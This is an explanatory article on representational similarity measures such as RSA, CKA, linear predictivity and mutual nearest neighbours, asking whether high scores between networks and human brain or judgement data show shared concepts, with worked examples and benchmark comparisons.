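# Whether representational similarity scores show that networks and humans share concepts

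## What is compared when a network is said to share human concepts?

Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems organise the same set of things in the same way. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers measure it to compare human brains and human judgements with artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units whose connections change in training. They usually report the result as a single number. Some infer from a high number that the network and the human share concepts, meaning that both divide the world into dogs and vehicles, or safe things and dangerous ones, along the same lines. Researchers and philosophers dispute whether the number can support that claim.

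*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) makes a typical comparison. It uses existing MRI recordings of eight people's brain responses to thousands of photographs of natural scenes, 907 of which all eight people saw. Mehta and Bonner put those 907 through image networks they had trained to sort pictures into classes. For each person and each network, they computed how much the responses to every pair of photographs differed, which gave a list of 410,871 differences. The score is the rank correlation between a person's list and a network's. It is 1 if both lists rank the pairs in the same order from most to least alike, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. By this score, averaged over the eight people, networks trained on as few as eight broad classes matched or beat a network of the same design trained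 on the usual 1,000.

### The lists of numbers on each side

In this field, a representation is the list of numbers that a system produces for one stimulus. For humans, the numbers come from voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany the firing of nerve cells, so each voxel indirectly measures the activity of many cells at once. Mehta and Bonner used voxels 1.8 millimetres across, discarded the unreliable ones, and kept between 2,415 and 4,834 per person in each of the two regions of visual cortex they studied. For networks, the numbers are the activations of units. Their main network passes a picture through seven layers of units before it outputs a class, and the last two of these layers have 4,096 units each.

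Each layer of a network represents the same photograph differently, so researchers have to choose which layer to compare with the brain. Mehta and Bonner picked the layer that matched the brain best on a separate group of photographs, then computed the score on the 907 photographs. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) takes the highest value across layers as the model's score. In both cases, the similarity reported for the network is that of its best-matching layer.

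The vector a model uses to represent a word, sentence or image is usually called an embedding. The stimulus set is the collection of images, words or sentences on which researchers compare two systems, which may receive the items in different forms. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2026) compared 31 vision and language models with the same brain-scanner recordings, giving the vision models photographs and the language models written captions. The vision models matched the brain in all the main visual regions. The language models matched mainly one region towards the side and back of the brain, which responds to bodies and movement, and scored near or below zero in early visual cortex, where image processing begins. A score therefore applies to a particular model layer and a particular brain region, not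 to the brain as a whole.

An item can also be a whole category. THINGS, a widely used collection, contains about 26,000 images of 1,854 kinds of object. Mehta and Bonner averaged the network's responses to all the images of each kind, so "gorilla", for example, has a single representation. The collection's compilers call the 1,854 entries "object concepts", but using this name does not presuppose that anything that responds to the pictures has the concepts.

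Much the same is true of "representation". *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) uses the word to mean that the activity of nerve cells carries content, which the brain transforms in order to act successfully. But anyone can compute a similarity score from two sets of lists, whether or not either system uses the differences in them.

### Three kinds of human data

Brain recordings are the first kind of human data, and they are noisy. A voxel's measured response varies somewhat when the same person sees the same photograph again, and responses also differ between people. No model can match the noise, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach given the variability of the human data. In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (2014), an early test of a deep network, Khaligh-Razavi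 and Kriegeskorte compared the network's layers with human inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, on 96 images of isolated objects. Without modification, none of the layers reached the ceiling, though the last two came close. They could not estimate a ceiling for their monkey recordings, which came from only two animals.

Some papers divide the raw score by the ceiling, as *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* does. If the ceiling is 0.4 and a model scores 0.3, the adjusted score is 0.75. This adjustment is reasonable for comparing models or brain regions fairly, but an adjusted score near 1 means only that the raw score is close to the highest these data allow, which may still be low if the data are noisy.

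Similarity judgements come from behaviour, such as the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least. The remaining two are counted as the most alike. The THINGS collection includes about 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people. These cover less than 0.5% of the possible triples of 1,854 objects, so its compilers fitted an embedding to the choices. The embedding gives each object 66 numbers, set so that the distances among objects predict which one people will pick. Mehta and Bonner use this embedding as the "human similarity judgements" they compare with a network. It describes the participants as a group rather than any one person.

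The remaining kind of data is semantic feature ratings. People see a word such as "dog" and rate on a scale how large the thing is, or how dangerous. A word's ratings on a dozen properties also form a list of numbers, but each number has a known meaning, unlike the activity of a voxel or a network unit. Collecting the ratings is laborious. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) observes that in early research, explicit ratings and pair-by-pair judgements scaled poorly and so covered only a small part of human concepts. The 1,854 objects in THINGS, for example, make more than 1.7 million pairs to judge.

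Brain recordings and people's judgements do not always agree. Kriegeskorte and Kievit compared recordings from inferior temporal cortex with people's explicit judgements of how different things are. Both separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. The judgements also separated human from non-human and man-made from natural, but these divisions were much weaker in the recordings. A network could match the recordings better by matching the judgements less well, and it is not obvious which match would make it more human.

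### Why researchers compare relations

A network layer's activations and a brain's responses cannot be compared entry by entry, because the two lists of numbers have different lengths and no entry in one has a counterpart in the other. Unit 12 of the layer does not correspond to voxel 12 or any other voxel. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that a unit has no counterpart in a second network either. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains. One family of scores estimates a mapping from one system to the other, but this requires a lot of extra data, as well as assumptions to constrain the mapping. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, for example, had models with 99 to 2,904,000 units to compare with a few hundred measured brain responses.

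Comparing relations among stimuli avoids the difficulty. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* offers an analogy with the layouts of two cities, Madison in Wisconsin and São Paulo. Their areas differ enormously, but their layouts could still be similar. One could list the distances between station, cathedral, market and university within each city and check whether the two lists follow the same pattern, without overlaying the maps. Similarly, each system gets its own table of distances between stimuli, and both tables have one row per stimulus, however many voxels or units the distances are computed from. The pattern of distances in a system's table is its representational geometry for those stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Kievit picture each stimulus as a point in a space with one dimension per nerve cell; the geometry is how the points lie relative to each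 other.

A long tradition held that an inner state represents a thing by resembling it. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed looking for the resemblance in the relations among inner states instead. A person's inner state for a square should be more like the one for a rectangle than the one for a flash of green light, even if nothing in the head is square. They called this a second-order isomorphism, meaning that the relations among inner states have the same structure as the relations among the things they represent. According to the history in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell applied the same idea to neural networks in 2000 and found that networks with different inputs and different numbers of units divided up their activation spaces in similar ways.

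Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, turned the idea into a general method for neuroscience, known as RSA. They proposed reducing brain recordings, behaviour and computational models to tables of distances, then comparing the tables. The comparison of the 907 photographs used this method. *The topology of representational geometry* counts more than 3,300 citations of the 2008 paper.

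A table of distances shows that the dog lies near the wolf, but not in what respect the two are similar. Khaous and Wisniewski describe this as a drawback of the method, because once the original dimensions are gone, everything depends on how the chosen items are arranged relative to one another.

### Five claims about DOG

Researchers can rest quite different claims on one score. Take the concept DOG (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) and a stimulus set of animals and vehicles. In rising order of strength, the claims are:

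- A recoverable distinction: from either system's response, an observer can work out whether the picture showed a dog or a cat.
- A matching arrangement: in both systems the dog lies close to the wolf, further from the horse and very far from the lorry, and so on through the tested items.
- The same features: dog and wolf lie close together in both systems for the same reason, for instance the shape of the muzzle, and not because of the muzzle in one system and the grass in the background in the other.
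- Carry-over to new items and judgements: the agreement holds for an unfamiliar breed, a line drawing or a dog in a raincoat, and it guides the same decisions, such as which of three animals is the odd one out.
- The same concept: both systems sort, generalise and reason by one category, DOG.

Two systems can both distinguish the same classes but arrange the items within them very differently. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw ten possible geometries for items of two classes, and an observer could tell the classes apart in eight of them. One system might keep dogs in a tight cluster, while another might scatter them among the cats but still leave a complicated boundary between the two.

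Two systems can arrange the same items in the same way while representing different features of them. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* retells an example from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore. One person thinks of animals in terms of size and speed, and another in terms of usefulness and furriness. Both put the dog at small on the first dimension and medium on the second, so it occupies the same point in both spaces. If the other animals also happened to fall into matching places, the two tables of distances would be identical, although the two people have quite different things in mind. The example does not show how often this happens with real networks and real pictures, which is an empirical question.

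Whether a match extends to new items is easier to test, at least in part. Mehta and Bonner chose layers on one group of photographs and scored them on another, so their scores do not depend on picking a layer to suit the test pictures. But both groups came from the same collection of natural scenes, so success on them is weak evidence about drawings or raincoats. Judgement is a separate matter. Kriegeskorte and Kievit argue that geometry gives a basis for generalisation, because other brain regions can easily group items that lie close together. Whether those regions, or a network's later layers, do group them that way has to be tested by examining what the system does next.

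Someone who has the concept DOG will accept that a shaved dog is still a dog and that a stuffed toy is not, and will expect a puppy to grow into a dog. Theories of content differ on how much of this the concept requires. The five claims are ordered by how much evidence they need, but the later ones do not strictly entail the earlier ones. For example, a vet and a small child may well share the concept DOG while judging the similarities among animals rather differently, so a low similarity score would not refute the strongest claim.

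RSA directly measures how closely the arrangement of the items in the set matches between two representations. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes the related criticism that single scores in general give the degree to which two representations are similar, but not how or why.

### What researchers conclude from the scores

Published conclusions are often higher on the list. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues, who had two early commercial models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, make odd-one-out choices among the 1,854 objects. They then fitted 66-number embeddings to the choices, as others had done for people. Many of the dimensions were easy to name ("animal-related" is one), and the embeddings agreed well with the human ones and with activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.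 *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* treats this and similar studies together as evidence of a shared geometry. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025), Doerig and colleagues trained image networks to produce a language model's embeddings from pixels, and these networks matched later visual areas better than almost every other model they tried. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla explain such resemblances by "shared organizing dimensions" that group stimuli on similar principles, which is a claim about features. To support it, they also look for dimensions common to their participants and relate them to what the scenes contain.

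Researchers also use the scores to decide what kind of learning produces human categories. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded in 2014 that a model of inferior temporal cortex needs training on labelled categories, because their deep network, trained on 1.2 million labelled images, came closest to the human recordings. The models without such labels also did not reproduce the brain's division between animate and inanimate things. Mehta and Bonner now argue that eight broad classes are enough, and they present such training as a way to bring AI systems' perception closer to people's.

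## How are the four kinds of similarity score calculated?

Researchers can score the similarity of two systems' representations in many ways. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 of them. According to Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), most measures either fit a mapping between the two systems' units, as linear predictivity does, or compare tables of relations among the stimuli, as RSA and CKA do. The mutual nearest-neighbour score also uses relations among the stimuli, but only which stimuli are closest to each one.

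Suppose that two systems represent each of four objects (an elephant, a mouse, a lorry and a thimble) by one number for animacy and one for size. System A doubles the size number and system B doubles the animacy number.

| Object | Animacy, size | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Mouse | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| Lorry | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
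| Thimble | (−1, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

Both systems contain the same information about the objects and differ only in how much weight they give each feature. Duplicate units can produce the same doubling as one stronger unit. A network with four identical size units and one animacy unit would have the same distances between objects as system A. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point for CKA that duplicating a feature changes its weight in the score, just as scaling it does.

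In the formulas below, X is one system's table of responses, with a row for each of the n stimuli and a column for each unit. Y is the other system's table, and xᵢ is the row of X for stimulus i. Here n is 4.

### What a score can ignore

The order in which a researcher lists a network's units is arbitrary, so a similarity score should not depend on it. An invariance is a change to a representation, such as reordering its units, that a score is designed to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a score as invariant to a group of changes if applying any of them to either system leaves the score the same. Such a score cannot distinguish a representation from a copy altered only by one of those changes.

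A rotation turns the arrangement of points without changing the distances between them. Each unit's new activation is a mixture of the old ones. Rotations, reflections and reorderings of the units are all orthogonal transformations. Uniform scaling multiplies every number by the same factor, and a shift adds the same list of numbers to every row.

Stretching multiplies values along one direction by a factor and leaves the other directions unchanged. To turn system A into system B, one has to double its extent along the animacy direction and halve it along the size direction. Rotations and stretches together can produce any invertible linear transformation, which is any linear remixing of the units that another can undo.

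Ignoring rotation is not always appropriate. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". The columns of semantic feature ratings also have fixed meanings, such as size or danger. Rotating the ratings would preserve the distances between items, but no column would represent size any more.

### Representational similarity analysis

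RSA correlates the two systems' lists of pairwise distances:

RSA(X, Y) = correlation of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) with d(yᵢ, yⱼ), over all pairs i < j

Here d is the chosen distance, and each pair of different stimuli counts once. Four objects make six pairs. With ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the table for system A is:

| System A | Elephant | Mouse | Lorry | Thimble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4.47 |
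| Mouse | 4 | 0 | 4.47 | 2 |
| Lorry | 2 | 4.47 | 0 | 4 |
| Thimble | 4.47 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The elephant and the thimble differ by 2 in animacy and 4 in size, so their distance is √(4 + 16) = 4.47. The table for system B is:

| System B | Elephant | Mouse | Lorry | Thimble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4.47 |
| Mouse | 2 | 0 | 4.47 | 4 |
| Lorry | 4 | 4.47 | 0 | 2 |
| Thimble | 4.47 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

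Both systems place elephant–thimble and mouse–lorry furthest apart, but they reverse the order of the other four pairs. Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, is 0.50, while Pearson's, which compares the distances themselves, is −0.16. Ranking turns the distances 2, 4 and 4.47 into evenly spaced ranks, so agreement on the most distant pairs raises Spearman's correlation considerably. By actual distance, those pairs are only slightly further apart than the middle ones, so the disagreement between 2 and 4 affects Pearson's correlation more than the agreement does.

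Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations. A scanner's signal may reflect nerve-cell activity non-linearly, so they expect a model to predict the order of the distances but not their exact proportions. If some of the models predict ties, for instance by making all animals equally distant from all vehicles, they prefer the rank correlation Kendall's τ_A to Spearman's, because Spearman's is then more likely to favour a crude category model over the true one. Kendall's τ_A subtracts the number of pairs of distances that the two systems order oppositely from the number they order alike, then divides the result by the total number of pairs, including ties. In the example, the systems order eight pairs alike and four oppositely, and the other three are ties, so τ_A is (8 − 4)/15, or 0.27.

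The choice of correlation can matter less in practice than it does with six distances. When Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla replaced Pearson's correlation with Spearman's in their analysis of brain-scanner data, the alignment strengths from the two methods correlated at 0.99 across brain regions.

The researcher also chooses the distance. *THINGSvision*, a software package for extracting network activations, offers four options. A popular one is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns across units or voxels. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* uses it for both networks and brains, on sets of 50 natural images, 40 artificial shapes and 10 letters, and then compares the tables by Spearman's correlation. Correlation distance ignores the overall strength of a response, so if one picture produces the same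 pattern as another at twice the strength, their distance is 0. It would be useless for the four objects, because two lists of two different numbers each always correlate at 1 or −1. Nili and colleagues also describe the Mahalanobis distance, which first recodes the responses to even out the noise across measurement channels.

RSA scores based on Euclidean distances don't change under rotation, shifts or uniform scaling. Cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two rows, also stays the same under rotation, but a shift can change it. Correlation distance can change under rotation because it subtracts each pattern's average across units, and rotation changes that average. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore limit the claim of rotation invariance in RSA to Euclidean measures of proximity.

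None of these distances ignores stretching in general, but rescaling the responses before computing the distances can remove some of it. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* first rescales each voxel and each network unit to have the same mean and spread across sounds. The same step would halve size in system A and animacy in system B, which would make the two systems identical and raise the RSA score from 0.50 to 1. This works only because the stretches run along single units. If a network spread size and animacy evenly over both units, rescaling the units would leave the stretch in place.

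### Centred kernel alignment

CKA compares tables of inner products. The researcher subtracts each unit's average across the stimuli, which is the "centred" part of the name. The inner product of two rows is then the sum of their entries multiplied pairwise. It is positive if the two stimuli move the system away from its average response in similar directions, and negative if they move it in opposite directions. "Kernel" is the general term for a function that gives the similarity of two items, and linear CKA uses the plain inner product. If K is the table for X and L the table for Y, the score is:

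CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Each sum covers every cell of the table, including the diagonal, where each stimulus is compared with itself. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes the score as a measure of the angle between the two tables.

The columns of the example already average zero. The elephant's inner products with the four objects are 5, −3, 3 and −5 in system A, and 5, 3, −3 and −5 in system B. Multiplying the two rows cell by cell and adding the results gives 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32. The other three rows also give 32, so the top of the fraction is 128. The squared entries in each row add up to 68, so each table's total is 272, and the bottom of the fraction is √(272 × 272) = 272. CKA is therefore 128/272, or 0.47. The diagonal, which RSA leaves out, contributes 100 of the 128.

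The same number can also be derived from the variance along each direction. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that linear CKA weights each shared direction by how much variance it carries in both systems. In system A, the squared size values add up to 16 and the squared animacy values to 4. In system B, the size values add up to 4 and the animacy values to 16. The overlap is 16 × 4 + 4 × 16 = 128. If both systems had stretched the same direction, it would have been 16 × 16 + 4 × 4 = 272. CKA ignores rotation, shifts and uniform scaling, but it gives a lower score when two systems emphasise different directions.

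Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity to stretching. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a popular measure at the time, lacks it. CCA finds the pair of weighted sums of units, one from each system, that correlates most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. Its score doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation, including stretching. Earlier work had defended this property by arguing that a network's next layer could undo any such transformation, leaving the output unchanged.

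Kornblith and colleagues made two objections to scores that ignore linear transformations of a layer's representations. The first is that these scores generally give the same value to every layer with at least as many units as there are stimuli, because a linear transformation can turn the representations of one such layer into those of any other. This is a practical problem because such layers are common.

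The other objection is that the strength of a direction carries information. Networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar high-variance directions, and they learn strong directions first. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses a related case, batch normalisation, which is a common network component that rescales units. The rescaling is an invertible linear transformation, but it changes how the network behaves, so it is unclear whether a score should ignore it.

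To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of the same ten-layer design from different random starts. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was its counterpart. CKA found the counterpart 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the two basic versions of CCA 1.4% and 10.6%. With Transformers, the design behind most language models, all the measures did reasonably well, and a version of CCA was slightly ahead of linear CKA. The test is good evidence that CKA can recognise the same layer in two copies of a network. It is weaker evidence that CKA can match network layers to brain regions, because nobody knows in advance which should correspond.

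CKA leaves fewer choices to the analyst than RSA, the main one being the kernel. Kornblith and colleagues tried both a linear kernel and a non-linear one that can emphasise small distances, and the two gave similar results in most of their experiments. Almost all later users have kept the linear kernel. The formula for linear CKA is older than its name, since it equals a coefficient that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker published in 1951 and another that statisticians introduced in 1976.

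CKA and RSA usually give different numbers, but they are closely related. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that they largely coincide once RSA includes a centring step. This step subtracts the row and column averages from each squared distance and adds back the overall average. In the example, all of these averages are 10, so centring simply subtracts 10. The elephant's squared distances in system A are 0, 16, 4 and 20. Subtracting 10 gives −10, 6, −6 and 10, and dividing by −2 gives 5, −3, 3 and −5, which are the inner products that CKA uses. Standard RSA skips the centring, drops the diagonal and often converts distances to ranks, so its results differ. In Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla's data, the region-by-region results of CKA and Pearson-based RSA correlated at 0.91.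 The region at the side of the brain scored higher with CKA than with RSA, and early visual cortex scored lower, which they attribute to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

Two systems can each score high against a third on RSA or CKA and still score low against each other. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out that measures based on RSA and CKA violate the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points cannot exceed the distance by way of a third. Systems A and B each have a CKA score of 0.86 with the original, unstretched coordinates, but only 0.47 with each other. Two networks could similarly match the human data well without matching each other closely.

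### Linear predictivity

Linear predictivity measures how well one system's features predict the other system's responses. The predictor is usually a network layer, and the target is usually a set of voxels or recorded nerve cells. For each target unit, the researcher looks for weights that predict the unit's response from the predictor's features, where predicted response = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + ….

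Finding the weights is difficult because a network layer often has more features than the experiment has stimuli. In that case many sets of weights usually fit the data perfectly, noise included, and most of them predict new responses badly. Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights. It chooses the table of weights W that minimises:

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors plus λ times the sum of squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary regression. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the fit depends less on noise in the data.

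Weights that fit one set of stimuli well may predict responses to others poorly, so researchers test them on held-out stimuli. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, follow a procedure typical of brain studies. They divide the images into five parts, fit the weights on four and predict responses to the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set. They choose λ from five values between 0.01 and 100 using a further four-way split of the images used for fitting, so the test images don't influence the choice. Each target unit's score is the Pearson correlation between its predicted and actual responses. They report the median score over up to 3,000 units, using the best-scoring layer of the predictor.

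In the example, linear predictivity is 1, because system B's animacy values are twice system A's and its size values are half of A's. A researcher could find these weights from the elephant, the mouse and the lorry, then predict the thimble's values in system B, −2 and −1, without error. Predicting A from B works equally well, with weights of 0.5 and 2. The fitted weights compensate for the stretch that lowered the CKA and RSA scores, and they would also compensate for a rotation.

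Ridge regression corrects for stretching less fully, because a faint feature needs a large weight and ridge regression penalizes large weights most. With λ = 4 and all four objects used for fitting, the animacy weight for predicting B from A drops from 2 to 1, while the size weight drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The predicted animacy values are half what they should be, but Pearson's correlation is still 1 because it ignores the scale of the predictions. R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for, falls to 0.79 because it does count errors in scale.

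Unlike the other three scores, linear predictivity depends on which system is used to predict the other. Suppose that system C represents only size, as 1 or −1. System A predicts C perfectly. System C predicts A's size values perfectly but cannot predict its animacy values at all, so it accounts for 16 of the 20 units of squared response in A, an R² of 0.8. Similarly, a network could predict a brain region perfectly and still contain much that the region lacks.

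The direction also affects what the score ignores. According to Kornblith and colleagues, regression without a penalty ignores invertible linear transformations of the predictor but not of the target. Stretching the target changes the score whenever the prediction is imperfect, as it always is with real recordings. For example, if system A had not doubled size, C would have accounted for 4 of 8 units, an R² of 0.5.

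### Mutual nearest neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, whether they learn from images or from text. They measured this mainly with the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each stimulus, the researcher lists its k closest neighbours in each system, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by k. The score is the average over all stimuli:

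score = (1/n) × Σ |Nₖ(xᵢ) ∩ Nₖ(yᵢ)| / k

Nₖ(xᵢ) is the set of the k stimuli closest to stimulus i in the first system, Nₖ(yᵢ) is the corresponding set in the second, and the vertical bars give the number of stimuli in both sets. Huh and colleagues used k = 10. In one experiment, they compared vision models with one another on 1,000 photographs. In another, they gave a vision model 1,024 images from Wikipedia and a language model the captions, treating each image and its caption as the same stimulus. Before measuring similarity, they scaled every representation to length 1 and capped its most extreme values.

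The mutual nearest-neighbour score is designed to leave out most of the geometry. CKA uses every pair of stimuli, but Huh and colleagues doubt that the exact similarity between two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, matters. They also describe a hybrid that computes CKA only over pairs that are k-nearest neighbours in both systems, and it becomes ordinary CKA when k is large enough to include every stimulus. Unlike the hybrid, the mutual nearest-neighbour score also ignores the order of the k neighbours and how near they are.

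In the example, the score at k = 1 is 0. The elephant's nearest neighbour is the lorry in system A, where size dominates, and the mouse in system B, where animacy dominates. The other three objects also have different nearest neighbours in the two systems. At k = 2 the score is 1. The elephant's two nearest neighbours are the lorry and the mouse in both systems, and their reversed order does not affect the score.

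The meaning of a score depends on both k and the number of stimuli, n. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the score must reach 1 as k approaches n, because both lists of neighbours then contain every stimulus. With a fixed k, adding stimuli makes the test finer. A picture's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 pictures may share only a broad category with it, while its ten nearest among a million are likely to be close matches.

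### The scores side by side

The entries for RSA assume Euclidean distances, and those for linear predictivity assume no ridge penalty.

| Score | What is compared | What is ignored | What a score of 1 means | Systems A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Distances between all pairs of stimuli | Rotation, shifts, uniform scaling; with rank correlation, also any change that keeps the order of the distances | With Spearman's correlation, both systems rank the pairs in the same order; with Pearson's, the distances follow a straight line | 0.50 (Spearman), −0.16 (Pearson) |
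| Linear CKA | Centred inner products between all stimuli | Rotation, shifts, uniform scaling | The two arrangements are identical apart from rotation, position and overall size | 0.47 |
| Linear predictivity | One system's responses and predictions from the other's features | Rotation and stretching of the predictor; predictor features that the target lacks | Weighted sums of the predictor's features reproduce the target's responses to held-out stimuli, up to scale if the measure is a correlation | 1 in both directions |
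| Mutual nearest neighbours | Each stimulus's k closest neighbours | Rotation, uniform scaling, the order of the k neighbours, and all distances beyond them | Every stimulus has the same k neighbours in both systems | 0 at k = 1, 1 at k = 2 |

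## How often do the scores disagree?

The four-object example is extreme because its two systems stretch opposite directions. For real networks, the scores usually agree in part. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 image networks with one another using eight scores. Each score gave a table of the similarity between every pair of networks. The tables from different scores correlated at 0.58 on average, so two scores can easily disagree about which networks are most alike.

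### Tests with a known answer

When two scores disagree, one may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested scores on the principle that a score should fall when a change affects what a network can do and stay high when it doesn't. They mainly compared linear CKA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations, and Procrustes distance. Procrustes distance rotates one system's arrangement of points to fit the other's as closely as possible, then adds up the squared distances that remain.

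One comparison used copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, that differed only in their random starting points. Such copies make very similar predictions, so one would expect a layer to be close to its counterpart in another copy. By CKA, layer 7 of one copy was closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. By weighted CCA, it was further from its counterpart than from any other layer of its own network.

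Next they deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those that carried the least variance. To see what the layer had lost, they trained a simple classifier on the remaining activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted the damage as detectable once the measured dissimilarity between the original and reduced layers exceeded that between two copies of BERT with different random starts. Weighted CCA reached this threshold after they had deleted about 55% of the directions, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%. Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%. CKA reached it only at 97%, with accuracy at 63% (guessing would give 50%).

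Ding and colleagues then turned these checks into a larger benchmark. They took the most accurate network or layer in a set as the reference. For each measure, they correlated the others' distance from the reference with how much less accurate they were. The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the language tests. A higher correlation means the measure tracks accuracy better.

| What varied | Accuracy tested on | CKA | Procrustes | Weighted CCA |
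|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Random start and number of deleted directions | Film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in the final stage of training | Trick sentences | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds in both stages of training | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Random seeds in both stages of training | Numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

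CKA did best when layers varied and worst when directions were missing. None of the measures was much use in the last two tests.

The third row also casts doubt on the assumption that copies with different random seeds are much the same. The 100 copies had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Weighted CCA's sensitivity to random seeds therefore partly reflected a real difference in behaviour, though it looked like a fault in the layer comparison. The "known" answer in such a test depends on which behaviour the researcher chooses to check.

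Klabunde and colleagues extended this approach in the ReSi benchmark, which applies its 24 scores to 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items). Two of its six tests check whether networks that differ more in accuracy, or in their individual answers, get lower similarity scores. Three others train groups of networks differently and check whether networks from the same group score as more alike than networks from different groups. Some groups learned from partly random labels, some from data containing a shortcut that gave away the answer, and some from data altered to different degrees. The remaining test checks whether nearby layers score as more alike than distant ones.

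No score was best on every test. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. It is closely related to the mutual nearest-neighbour score, but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear on at least one of the two lists. RSA didn't stand out overall, though it did very well on some tests. In ResNet18, a common image network, RSA's correlation with the distance between layers was 0.97, compared with 0.87 for CKA and 0.55 for linear regression. But CKA scored a perfect 1 at separating ResNet18 networks trained on labels with different amounts of randomness, while RSA scored 0.75.

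Small choices in preparing the data can matter as much as the choice of score. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the researcher first scales both representations to the same overall size. For one graph network, the scaled version correlated at 0.63 with differences in the networks' outputs, and the unscaled version at −0.18.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that these tests have a weakness because nobody can fully control what a network learns. Two networks from the same group might still work differently inside, and a score that correctly separated them would do worse on the test.

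### Scores and behaviour

Bo and colleagues also asked which scores best track how networks behave. They trained a linear classifier on a late layer of each of their 19 networks and recorded its answers on 20 sets of images, including silhouettes, faces and flowers. They measured how closely each pair of networks matched in their answers and mistakes. The different measures of behaviour had an average correlation of 0.85 and agreed with one another much better than the similarity scores did.

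Procrustes distance correlated best with behaviour (0.70), followed by CKA (0.66), RSA (0.53), linear predictivity (0.30) and CCA (0.22). Bo and colleagues attribute linear predictivity's low correlation to its flexibility, since a trained network can predict an untrained one's activations fairly well. The gap between trained and untrained networks was 3.73 times the spread of the scores with Procrustes distance, but only 0.55 times with linear predictivity. So the scores can disagree even when the networks are very different.

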